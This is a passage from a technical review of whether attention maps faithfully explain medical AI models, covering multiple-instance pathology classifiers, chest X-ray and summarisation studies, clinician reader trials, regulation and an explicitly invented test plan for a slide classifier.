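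Whether a model relies on the marked region can also depend on the dataset. The attention weights of CheXagent, another vision-language model for chest X-rays, are not accessible, so the researchers covered either the radiologists' box or a random region of the same size and compared the effects. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, which could be due to chance. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blurring. A heatmap that matched the boxes perfectly could therefore show what the model relies on in VinDr-CXR but be misleading on PadChest.

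### Source sentences in clinical summaries

Attention did much better in a study of medical text. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used attention to link each sentence of a summary to the sentences it came from. Two models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and the medically trained HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, summarised 1,603 radiology reports and 1,662 conversations between doctors and patients.

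For each new token, the method averages the attention to the source over all layers and heads, then sums it within each source sentence. The token counts as a vote for the sentence with the largest total. Each summary sentence cites every source sentence that receives more than a set share of the votes from its own tokens. Yan and colleagues scored these citations against reference citations using F1, here out of 100.

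| | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for sources, radiology reports | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| F1 for sources, conversations | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| AUROC for unsupported statements, attention | 0.586 | 0.767 |
| AUROC for unsupported statements, text similarity | 0.697 | 0.764 |

Random citations scored between 27 and 31, and the sources the models named when asked scored little better. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the reference citations, and the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand. The scores therefore measure agreement with a language model, which is a weaker standard than the radiologists' boxes and masks.

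The same attention weights were less useful for flagging statements that the source did not support. Yan and colleagues scored each summary sentence by how strongly its tokens attended to their top source sentence, assuming that attention would be more scattered for invented statements. For HuatuoGPT, the score's AUC was 0.767, about the same as that of a simple measure of each statement's similarity to the closest source sentence. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of statements raised the share of the remaining statements that the source supported from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent.

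Qwen3 scored only slightly better than guessing, even when the researchers used the highest attention value in each sentence, the best of several options they compared. The average, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, gave Qwen3 an AUROC of 0.518. Yan and colleagues attribute HuatuoGPT's better results to its medical training, but the two models also come from different generations of the Qwen family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

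Finding the right source also doesn't guarantee that a statement is accurate. The source fully supported only 63 per cent of the HuatuoGPT statements with correct citations. A summary can draw on the right sentence and still get the diagnosis, the side of the body or a negation wrong. Attention can help a doctor find the relevant passage, but the doctor still has to read it to check the statement.

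Several differences between the tasks may explain why attention found source sentences much better than it found influential parts of X-rays. A summary often repeats words from its source, and a language model uses attention to carry information from those words to the new text. Yan and colleagues also combined weights over every token of a sentence, so errors in single weights could cancel out, and they had to choose only among whole sentences. The X-ray maps relied on the attention of one token, just before a yes-or-no answer, to choose among 256 squares. By then, earlier layers had mixed information from different parts of the image and the question. The model could also sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, as LLaVA-RAD almost always did.

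The two studies also tested attention differently. The X-ray audit tested whether covering a region changed the answer, while the summarisation study checked only whether the cited sentence contained the relevant information. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their citations are correlational. To find out whether a cited sentence had caused a statement, they would have needed to delete that sentence and generate the summary again.

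## Training models so that attention matches removal

Ordinary training optimizes a model only to classify bags correctly and puts no other constraint on its attention weights. If that is why the weights often don't match removal effects, changing the training should bring the two closer. Several groups have made such changes, and their results can be used to test this explanation.

### Outputs that are sums

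Javed and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture. Standard ABMIL averages the feature vectors and then classifies the average. Their design, Additive MIL, passes each weighted feature vector through the classifier separately and adds up the results:

$$F_c(X) = \sum_m g_c(a_m h_m).$$

The term for instance $m$ is its contribution to class $c$. Contributions can be negative, can differ between classes, and add up exactly to the output. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) describes Additive MIL's explanations as faithful for this reason, but adds that a heatmap of important regions still gives users limited insight.

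An instance's exact contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. If $g_c$ is linear and has no constant term, the contribution is $a_m s_m$, which equals the effect of zeroing the instance but not of deleting it. ABMIL with a linear classifier is therefore already an additive model, so the new design makes a difference only when the classifier is non-linear.

A sum, however, handles combinations poorly. In the Adjacent Pairs task, a bag with a 3 and a 4 is positive, while a bag with two 3s or two 4s is negative. Suppose attention is equal, a 3 contributes $u$ and a 4 contributes $v$. Correct classification then requires $u+v$ to be positive but both $2u$ and $2v$ to be negative, which is impossible. Unequal attention helps a little, because a digit's weight depends on the rest of the bag.

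Chraki and colleagues found that Additive MIL classified bags less well than ABMIL and TransMIL on Adjacent Pairs. Its AUC was 81.0, against 85.7 for ABMIL and 94.6 for TransMIL, which lets instances exchange information. On real slides, the gap between Additive MIL and ABMIL was mostly small. It was 3.0 points on lung cancer subtypes (94.6 against 97.6) and between 0.5 and 1.6 points on breast cancer subtypes, TP53 mutations and lymph node tumours.

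### A second attention map

CAR-MIL, the method that Chraki and colleagues propose, keeps the ABMIL architecture and changes the loss. In training, the model processes each bag through two branches. The first is an ordinary ABMIL, whose attention scores $e$ lead to class scores $F$. The second uses the same feature vectors and the same classifier but has its own attention layer, whose scores $e'$ lead to class scores $F'$. Any difference between $F$ and $F'$ therefore comes from attention alone. The loss is

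$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{CE}(F, Y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(F - F', Y) + \lambda\,D(e, e'),$$

where CE is the standard classification loss and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the added terms. The first term trains the first branch to classify the bag. The second term is small when the switch to the second branch lowers the score of the true class more than the scores of the others. The third penalises the distance between the two sets of attention scores, measured either by their mean absolute difference or by the angle between them.

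The second branch has to spoil the prediction with as little change as possible. In the four-instance bag from the algebra above, lowering the attention score of instance 1 by 1 reduces the output from 1.3 to only 1.06. Raising the score of instance 3, which counts against the positive class, by 1 reduces it to 0.21. The second map should therefore brighten over evidence against the positive class.

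Chraki and colleagues derive the general rule for a linear classifier and small changes. With two classes, the best instance to change has the largest absolute value of $a_m(s_m - S)$. This expression is the leave-one-out formula without its denominator, so the added loss relates the difference between the two maps to removal effects.

In practice the changes were not always small. On BRACS breast tissue slides, the two maps had a correlation of −0.67 when the loss used the mean absolute difference. When attention scores vary little, two maps can be close in absolute terms and still have nearly opposite rankings.

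The table shows how well several kinds of score matched the known evidence in the digit tasks. "Supporting" is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding digits that support the bag's label. "Both" averages this with the area for finding digits that oppose the label. Each value is a mean over ten training runs.

| Score | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both | 4-Bags, supporting | 4-Bags, both |
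|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| ABMIL, attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| ABMIL, single-instance score | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Additive MIL, contributions | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| CAR-MIL, attention | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The score on 4-Bags rose from 53.1 with ABMIL to 89.7 with CAR-MIL, but CAR-MIL had two maps and ABMIL had one. To find opposing digits with ABMIL, Chraki and colleagues reversed its attention ranking, which cannot work if both supporting and opposing digits get high attention. CAR-MIL used its second map to find them. For supporting digits, where each model used a single map, the two models scored the same.

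The single-instance score is a fairer comparison for CAR-MIL because it can also distinguish the two kinds of evidence. It came within 2 points of CAR-MIL on 4-Bags without any change to training, and it was slightly better at finding supporting digits. So on this task the added loss mostly supplied information that a user could have got by running an ordinary ABMIL model on one digit at a time.

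Adjacent Pairs gives better evidence that training can improve the first map itself, whose score for supporting digits rose from 76.9 to 85.7. CAR-MIL also classified those bags better, with an AUC of 94.1 against 85.7, although both AUCs varied by about 6 points between runs. The better map may therefore partly reflect a better classifier, since a model that has learned more of the rule can highlight more of the right evidence.

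These scores measure how well the maps match the labelling rule, not the model's behaviour. Chraki and colleagues therefore also ran the ordered-removal test on CAR-MIL. Its confidence fell smoothly, whereas ABMIL's had not fallen steadily. For CAR-MIL, however, they ranked instances by the discrepancy between the two branches' attention scores. The curve supports that discrepancy as a measure of importance, but it is weaker evidence about the first map, which a doctor would normally see. The two curves also come from different classifiers, one of which may depend on fewer patches.

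On CAMELYON16, the effect of this training on finding tumour depended on the architecture. ABMIL's score, already high at 93.2, rose to 94.8 with one distance measure and fell to 91.7 with the other. DSMIL's score rose from 80.6 to 87.8, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 11.2 to 2.9. TransMIL's score rose only from 28.2 to 32.6, although its slide AUC was 99.7.

TransMIL approximates attention, so it does not produce the exact scores that CAR-MIL is meant to constrain. Chraki and colleagues therefore duplicated the last transformer block and applied the loss to attention maps from the two copies. This did not change how earlier layers mix patches, which may be why the map hardly improved.

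Earlier in 2026, the same researchers published a simpler method, CIA-MIL. During training, it compares the learned attention with random attention and rewards the model when the learned weights make a difference to the prediction. Averaging thousands of patches with random weights gives almost the same result as averaging them with equal weights, so this should discourage the nearly uniform attention that Haab and colleagues found in their bad models. The method does not specify which patches' weights should change.

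CIA-MIL's removal curve followed a similar trend to CAR-MIL's, so a learned second map may not be necessary for that result. On TP53 mutations, CIA-MIL had an AUC of 77.5, between ABMIL's 74.0 and CAR-MIL's 78.1, but on lung subtypes its AUC was the lowest of the three, at 96.5.

### Small subsets that carry the prediction

A reader who looks only at the brightest patches on a map assumes that they are enough for the diagnosis and that the model needed them. Li and Su turned these assumptions into pass-or-fail criteria by setting tolerances for measures like the sufficiency and comprehensiveness used for text. A selection of patches is sufficient if keeping only those patches changes the output by no more than a set amount, and necessary if removing them changes it by at least a set amount. The third criterion, recoverability, applies to models that learn soft selections in training, giving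 each patch a value between 0 and 1. It requires that the prediction hardly change when a cut-off turns these values into a definite list of patches.

Their method, GCE-MIL, adds a small network to an existing MIL model to compute such a value, called a gate, for each patch. A penalty keeps the average gate near 0.05. Another loss term favours patches that match eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "mitotic activity", according to a pretrained model that links pathology images with text. After training, GCE-MIL selects every patch with a gate above 0.5, then adds more until the selection covers all eight descriptions.

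Li and Su tested this with nine MIL models on four classification and five survival datasets. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the prediction from the whole slide.

| Patches chosen by | Only these patches kept | These patches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradients | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

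High-attention patches preserved the prediction much better than randomly chosen ones, but removing them had little effect. One reason is that many slides contain more evidence than the model needs. In ABMIL models trained on BRACS, a search for sets of eight patches that each preserved the prediction found an average of 2.2 non-overlapping sets per slide, and 73 per cent of slides had at least two. Choosing patches in order of attention produced almost as many, 2.1 per slide, while random choice produced 0.07. Attention was therefore quite good at finding sufficient evidence, but no one set was usually necessary, because removing it left another.

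GCE-MIL's strong result when only the selected patches are kept is partly due to its design. In an ABMIL model, a gate of 0.01 cuts a patch's attention to a hundredth before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Unselected patches therefore hardly affect the whole-slide prediction, and discarding them changes little. The loss in performance after removing the selected patches is more informative, because the unselected patches then share all the attention and still cannot replace them. Training evidently made the models depend more on a small part of the slide.

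The size of that effect is uncertain because Li and Su report two different figures for what they define as the same quantity. GCE-MIL leads attention by a factor of about five on the loss when each method's patches are removed (0.176 versus 0.033), but by a factor of less than three on "complement degradation" (0.277 versus 0.107).

GCE-MIL's selections were also more stable than those based on attention. When Li and Su repeated the procedure with random variations, two GCE-MIL selections shared on average 61 per cent of the patches that appeared in either, compared with 33 per cent for attention. The average F1 score over the classification datasets rose by 0.024. In an audit of failures, selections that were not necessary outnumbered ones that were not sufficient in most datasets, so redundancy remained a problem even after training.

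*ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) puts the two requirements into the loss. Its transformer gives each patch a selection value $z$ between 0 and 1 and processes three versions of every slide. The full bag contains the original feature vectors, the keep bag multiplies each vector by $z$, and the drop bag multiplies it by $1-z$. Training pushes the probability of the true class to at least a target value in the keep bag and below a set limit in the drop bag. Further terms favour selections that are small and close together on the slide.

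Jung and colleagues measured the result by revealing patches in order of their selection scores and counting how many the model needed to give the true class a probability of 0.9. The average was 8.2 patches for lung cancer subtypes (out of about 6,000 per slide), 16.0 for breast cancer subtypes and 7.2 for prostate cancer. Slide AUC on the lung task rose from 0.969 to 0.983, but ReaMIL started from the trained baseline, so it had more training.

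They did not calculate these counts for the baseline, on the grounds that it has no selection scores. But they could have ranked its patches by attention or single-instance score and revealed them in the same way. Without that comparison, the 8.2 figure does not show that the new training reduced the number of patches the model needs. The ABMIL models on BRACS, which had no such training, could often preserve a prediction with eight patches.

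A more basic problem is that the drop bag still held information about the subtype on the lung slides. The true class had an average probability of 0.000 in the drop bag, which Jung and colleagues take as confirmation that the rest of the slide is not predictive. But the task has two classes of similar size, so the true class would average about 0.5 if the drop bag held no information about the subtype. An average near zero means that the model gave almost all the probability to the wrong subtype on nearly every slide, which is possible only if the drop bag still distinguished the two subtypes.

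The loss rewarded a low probability for the true class, and the model apparently learned to recognise the subtype and predict the other one. The information it used could come from the unselected patches, or from the selected ones, which the drop bag fades but does not delete. A model trained on a removal test can therefore get an excellent score without having the property that the test is supposed to measure. A target probability of 0.5 for the drop bag would have matched the stated aim better.

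### Learning to read the weights

The methods above change the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead presents a method that learns how to interpret the attention weights of an unchanged model. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, which are usually averaged into one map, with every head counted equally. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a question about the distances of a footballer's field goals. One head attends to the three relevant numbers in the source text, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words.

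Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. If $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $i$ while the model writes a sentence, the importance of that source is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i).$$

A source can be a word, a sentence or a longer passage. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 texts and ran the model 32 times on each, removing a random subset of the sources each time, half of them on average. They removed a source by blocking all attention to it in every layer and head, which also blocks the indirect routes that remain when a weight is zeroed in only one layer. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total importance of the remaining sources and the model's log-odds of writing the same sentence.

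The 64,000 runs are needed only once. For a new text, AT2 needs only the attention weights that the model has already computed. If the software has not stored them, recalculating them takes less than half as long as one ordinary run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new texts in two ways. They removed the five highest-scoring sources and recorded how far the probability of the sentence fell, and they checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. They compared AT2 with a linear model fitted separately to each text from actual removals. AT2 performed about as well as this direct method, which needed at least 32 extra runs per text to reach that level. AT2 also consistently beat gradients and average attention. Average attention performed particularly poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 still matched the direct method there.

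Both readings of Phi-3.5-mini used the same attention weights, so the weights contained information about removal effects that was lost in averaging. A fixed set of coefficients recovered much of it. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned for single words also worked for whole sentences.

This qualifies the case against attention made by Jain and Wallace and later critics, because a raw weight can be a poor measure of importance and still help predict it. The chest X-ray audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan mostly averaged attention over heads, so its poor results do not rule out a better way of combining them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the idea to images, using the attention of 1,152 separate heads to predict the effect of removing a region.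 Standard ABMIL has only one weight per patch, but its leave-one-out formula makes a similar correction by combining that weight with the patch's prediction score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits to AT2. It adds the scores of individual sentences, so it cannot represent two sentences that matter only together. The direct method it matched has the same limit. Attention weights also reflect every candidate for the next word. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model may attend to evidence for both, and the weights do not show which evidence supports the word it writes.

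*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language-model classifiers, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. The researchers learned coefficients that predict leave-one-out scores from attention, then tested the resulting rankings against passages people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. On 20 of 24 models, the method's top-ranked passage was a marked one more often than the top passage by leave-one-out was, even though the method was trained only on leave-one-out scores.

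Redundancy explains part of this. The two methods were about equal on texts where removing one passage could greatly change the prediction. The learned scores were better on other texts, including those that contained the same evidence twice. In those texts, each copy has a leave-one-out score near zero but can still receive attention. The same coefficients apply to all texts, so what they capture from texts with one decisive passage can carry over to texts with several.

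However, the test measures plausibility, and the learned scores did well on it even when the model's answer was wrong. Cheng and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to find passages relevant to the question, whatever the model's answer. But an auditor trying to explain a wrong answer would need the passages that led to it, and a ranking that still favors evidence for the right answer could hide the cause of the mistake.

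## Attention maps in medical decisions

A wrong attention map does different harm depending on who relies on it, and each use needs its own test.

### Four uses of a map

Before releasing a model, developers check its attention maps for signs of a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a 2026 review, notes that attention on tissue folds, debris or scanner artefacts may mean the model has learned a spurious pattern. A misleading map can hide a shortcut or suggest one that doesn't exist. *Multiple Instance Learning for the Detection of Lymph Node and Omental Metastases* (2025) describes an ABMIL model for finding ovarian cancer that has spread. Two pathologists examined a sample of its heatmaps and found more attention on the background tissue of the lymph nodes than on the cancer. The model may have relied on something in the background, or it may have used the cancer while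 its attention was higher elsewhere, as some of Haab and colleagues' accurate models did. To tell which, the developers would have to remove the cancer from the slides, then the background, and compare the predictions.

A clinician looking at an attention map is usually deciding whether to accept the model's prediction for one patient. A map that highlights a real tumour can make a wrong diagnosis look well founded, and one that highlights fat can lead a doctor to dismiss a correct diagnosis. A removal test checks whether the map reflects the model, but only a reader study, in which doctors judge cases with and without the map, can show whether it improves their decisions. The study has to include cases that the model gets wrong.

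Researchers looking for new biomarkers care more about the disease than the model, and a wrong map can lead them to run experiments on irrelevant cells. They need to check whether the same tissue features stand out in retrained models and in new patients, and whether a separate laboratory measurement confirms them. MSIntuit, an approved European tool, predicts a DNA repair defect from slides of bowel cancer. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026), its most predictive regions often lay outside the tumour. The heatmap cannot show whether those regions reflect real biology or a shortcut.

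A manufacturer may also include an attention map to meet a transparency duty. If the map is wrong, hospitals and regulators will believe that users can check the model when they can't. The evidence should match the claim on the label. Claiming that the map explains the model's decision requires much more evidence than claiming that it shows where the attention weights were high.

Chen and Xu (2025), in *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on MIL*, proposed adding a risk score and an attention heatmap to pathologists' viewing software, and said the interpretability that heatmaps provide is essential for building clinical trust. They trained their models on 210 patients. Even in its best test round, their ABMIL model recognised none of the few medium-risk patients, and the software could have drawn a convincing heatmap for each of those errors.

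### Heatmaps from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

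The first two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with an explanation (226 people). The explanation was a heatmap on the X-ray marking the areas the model focused on, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

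Baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmap recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. It may have had no effect, and even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that most of the loss without explanations was in specificity, which means clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

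These heatmaps made the fault visible. For the model biased by age, they highlighted features such as low bone density, far from any sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told MDedge that the team had meant the error to be obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. A heatmap can therefore show what a model used and still fail to protect the patient, and no removal test would have predicted that failure.

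The result may not carry over fully to pathology. The study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average and not imaging specialists. A pathologist would recognise the tissue under a red patch more readily than a hospital doctor recognises thin bone on an X-ray. But in a slide classifier, the red often falls on real tumour however the model used that tissue, and in those cases the pathologist would see nothing suspicious in the map.

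### Pathologists and AI advice

Recent studies with pathologists have mostly tested predictions without maps. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without a model's prediction, four weeks apart. With the prediction, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent and the median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds.

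The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of these, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's error. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so these matches are not clear evidence of blind trust. The prediction turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in only 12 readings.

Pathologists more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct prediction. Their assisted readings were 91.7 per cent accurate, which leaves about 440 wrong readings, and the model's prediction was right in roughly 340 of these. A useful explanation would therefore have to help pathologists accept correct predictions as well as reject wrong ones. The paper presents attention maps as clinically useful, but the pathologists in the trial did not see them. Guo and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether showing pathologists where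 the evidence is would help.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. Overall performance improved, but the experts abandoned correct first judgements after wrong advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Under time pressure, they relied more on the AI, and these reversals were no more frequent but produced larger errors. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. An attention map that takes time to interpret may be least useful under time pressure.

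One study outside pathology separates the effect of a heatmap from that of the prediction. According to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a gradient-based heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent without AI to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the heatmap added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and since the heatmap always came last, some of it could have come from looking at the scan again.

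Other studies measure which explanations clinicians prefer. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a 2025 study of prostate cancer grading, pathologists preferred Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Preference measures plausibility, and Jabbour and colleagues' study shows that clinicians can follow a model even when its explanation should have made them distrust it. There is even less evidence for attention maps on slides. In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett’s esophagus pathology* (2026), one pathologist reviewed the maps of five models on four slides and found that they only partly covered the relevant structures.

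Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also found that explanations sometimes encouraged over-reliance when they seemed very reassuring. In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, four algorithms for classifying bowel polyps were more accurate on images where more of the heatmap covered the polyp. A doctor who can see the polyp could therefore use a misplaced heatmap as a warning. This check is harder on a slide with 40,000 patches, because the doctor may not know whether there is a tumour or where it is.

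### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that explanations of single cases give false assurance. A heatmap marks a region without showing which of its features influenced the model. Red over part of a lung could mean that the model responded to an infection, the outline of the heart or a quirk of the image's texture. Readers tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe the same danger in pathology and call it confirmation bias.

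Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation, on the developers' own data and at other hospitals, than on explanations. They compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because it works, although nobody fully understands how. They also warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology took a similar view of AI-based biomarkers. The panel classed performance, generalisability and a sound reference standard as essential, and explainability only as recommended.

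An explanation can expose a shortcut that accuracy figures miss. During the pandemic, many groups trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues examined such models with heatmaps and other methods. As *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* recounts, they found that the models relied on side markers, annotations and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs. The models had looked accurate on test images from the same sources as the training data.

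The same example also supports Ghassemi and colleagues, because the models did badly on X-rays from new hospitals. External validation would have revealed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped to show what it was. But external validation can miss a shortcut that the second hospital shares, for instance if its pathologists also mark tumours in ink. A heatmap can also look right while the model uses a shortcut, as happened when Kaczmarzyk and colleagues put blue squares on healthy slides.

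Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, but object to using them to justify a decision about one patient. Developers can examine hundreds of maps, form a suspicion and test it by removing tissue from the images, but a doctor with one map and a waiting patient can't do this.

### The 2026 pathology recommendations

In their August 2026 recommendations, Innani and colleagues do not consider explanations strictly necessary in every case, but think that explanations contribute to trust, especially in high-stakes decisions and regulatory review. They accept attention maps as a quick way to see where a model focuses, but advise against using them in place of a proper evaluation of the explanation. They also consider high attention easier to interpret on slides the model classifies as positive than on those it classifies as negative.

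For attention maps, they ask developers to

- compare the highlighted areas with regions marked by experts and with measured tissue features, such as the density of cell nuclei
- check that the maps stay stable across hospitals, scanners and stains
- alter or remove attended regions to see whether the prediction depends on them.

More generally, they recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and describing where the two disagree. Agreement strengthens the evidence, and a pathologist can review the cases where the methods disagree. This is sensible, though both methods can agree and still be wrong.

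They propose requiring more evidence as the risk rises. Pictures may be enough for a low-risk use, such as sorting slides before a pathologist reads them. Moderate-risk uses should come with numerical tests of faithfulness, and high-risk uses with several methods tested at several sites. They set no pass marks, and they point out that pathology has no shared benchmark for explanations.

They suggest using the more faithful methods during development and archiving the results, but showing clinicians only fast maps such as attention in daily use, because the more faithful methods can be slow. But a good result for relevance propagation is not evidence that the attention map is faithful, so developers need to test the map that clinicians will see. For ABMIL, speed is a weak reason to choose attention, since single-instance scores require little extra computation once the model has encoded the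 patches.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" allow for devices that offer no explanation.

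The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that an outside body must assess. Such systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing them must be able to override the output and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

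Neither text requires manufacturers to test whether an explanation is faithful. Innani and colleagues observe that the FDA's framework and the rules for Europe's CE mark do not specify what counts as sufficient evidence of explainability, so neither developers nor reviewers know what evidence is required. A manufacturer could therefore offer an untested attention map as its contribution to transparency. Some approved products avoid part of this problem by displaying something other than attention. Paige Prostate, for example, marks regions with a high probability of cancer, which pathologists can check directly against the tissue.

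### A test plan for one slide classifier

Suppose a hospital group has an ABMIL model for detecting breast cancer in lymph node slides and wants to show pathologists its attention map. The group sets aside 200 slides from two hospitals, 80 with tumour and 120 without. Before looking at any results, it writes down what the map should show and what result would count as a failure. The results below are invented for illustration.

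**Retraining.** The team trains ten copies of the model from different random seeds and compares their attention maps on a separate set of slides. All ten have an AUC between 0.97 and 0.98. On tumour slides, nine put their highest attention on the tumour and one puts it on fat. The team could not have identified that copy from its AUC. They pick one of the nine for release and run the remaining tests on it, because pathologists will see that copy's maps.

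In the patch-flipping test, the team removes patches, once from the top and once from the bottom, using three rankings: attention, the single-instance score, and the average of several random orders. It calculates the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area between the two removal curves, separately for tumour and healthy slides.

| Ranking | SRG, tumour slides | SRG, healthy slides |
|---|---|---|
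| Random order | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Single-instance score | 0.78 | 0.02 |

On tumour slides, attention does far better than random order and comes close to the single-instance score. On healthy slides, no ranking has much effect, as expected. Pooling all 200 slides would have given attention an SRG of about 0.29 and hidden this difference. The team had decided in advance that attention must come within 0.10 of the single-instance score at each hospital. They chose this margin by judgement because no accepted standard exists. The team also examines the slides with the lowest SRG individually, because a good average can hide wrong maps for some patients.

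Even with a good ranking, the model could be using a shortcut based on something missing from the slide. The team therefore deletes the whole tumour, with a margin of about a millimetre, from each of the 80 tumour slides. The model should then classify nearly all of them as healthy. If it doesn't, the team has to find out what else the model is using before anyone sees a map.

With the usual rescaling, all 120 healthy slides have red areas. The team switches to the attention scores before softmax and colours only patches above a fixed cut-off, chosen so that one patch in 1,000 exceeds it on a separate set of healthy slides. A healthy slide of 20,000 patches will still have about 20 coloured patches on average. That is too many for a pathologist to treat each one as a finding, so the software shows no map when the model predicts "no tumour". The team must set the cut-off again whenever it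 retrains the model, because retraining can raise or lower the scores overall.

**The label.** The wording depends on the results.

| Result on tumour slides | What the software may call the map |
|---|---|
| Attention comes close to the single-instance score | Areas that most affected the model's tumour score |
| Attention beats random order but falls well short of the single-instance score | Areas the model weighted most, which may not explain its answer |
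| Attention is no better than random order | No attention map for clinicians |

For the invented model, only the first label is justified. "Tumour area" would require comparing the map with pathologists' outlines, including how much tumour the map leaves uncoloured. "Reasons for the diagnosis" is not justified because the map doesn't show which feature of the tissue mattered. If the model has a linear classifier, the team could do better by displaying each patch's signed leave-one-out effect, which would also separate evidence for tumour from evidence against it.

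The team would also need a reader study to claim that the map helps pathologists catch the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong on 3 per cent of slides, a random sample of 300 would contain about nine errors, too few to measure any benefit. The team would have to add extra slides that the model gets wrong, without telling the pathologists how many, and compare how often they catch the errors when they see the prediction alone and when they also see the map.
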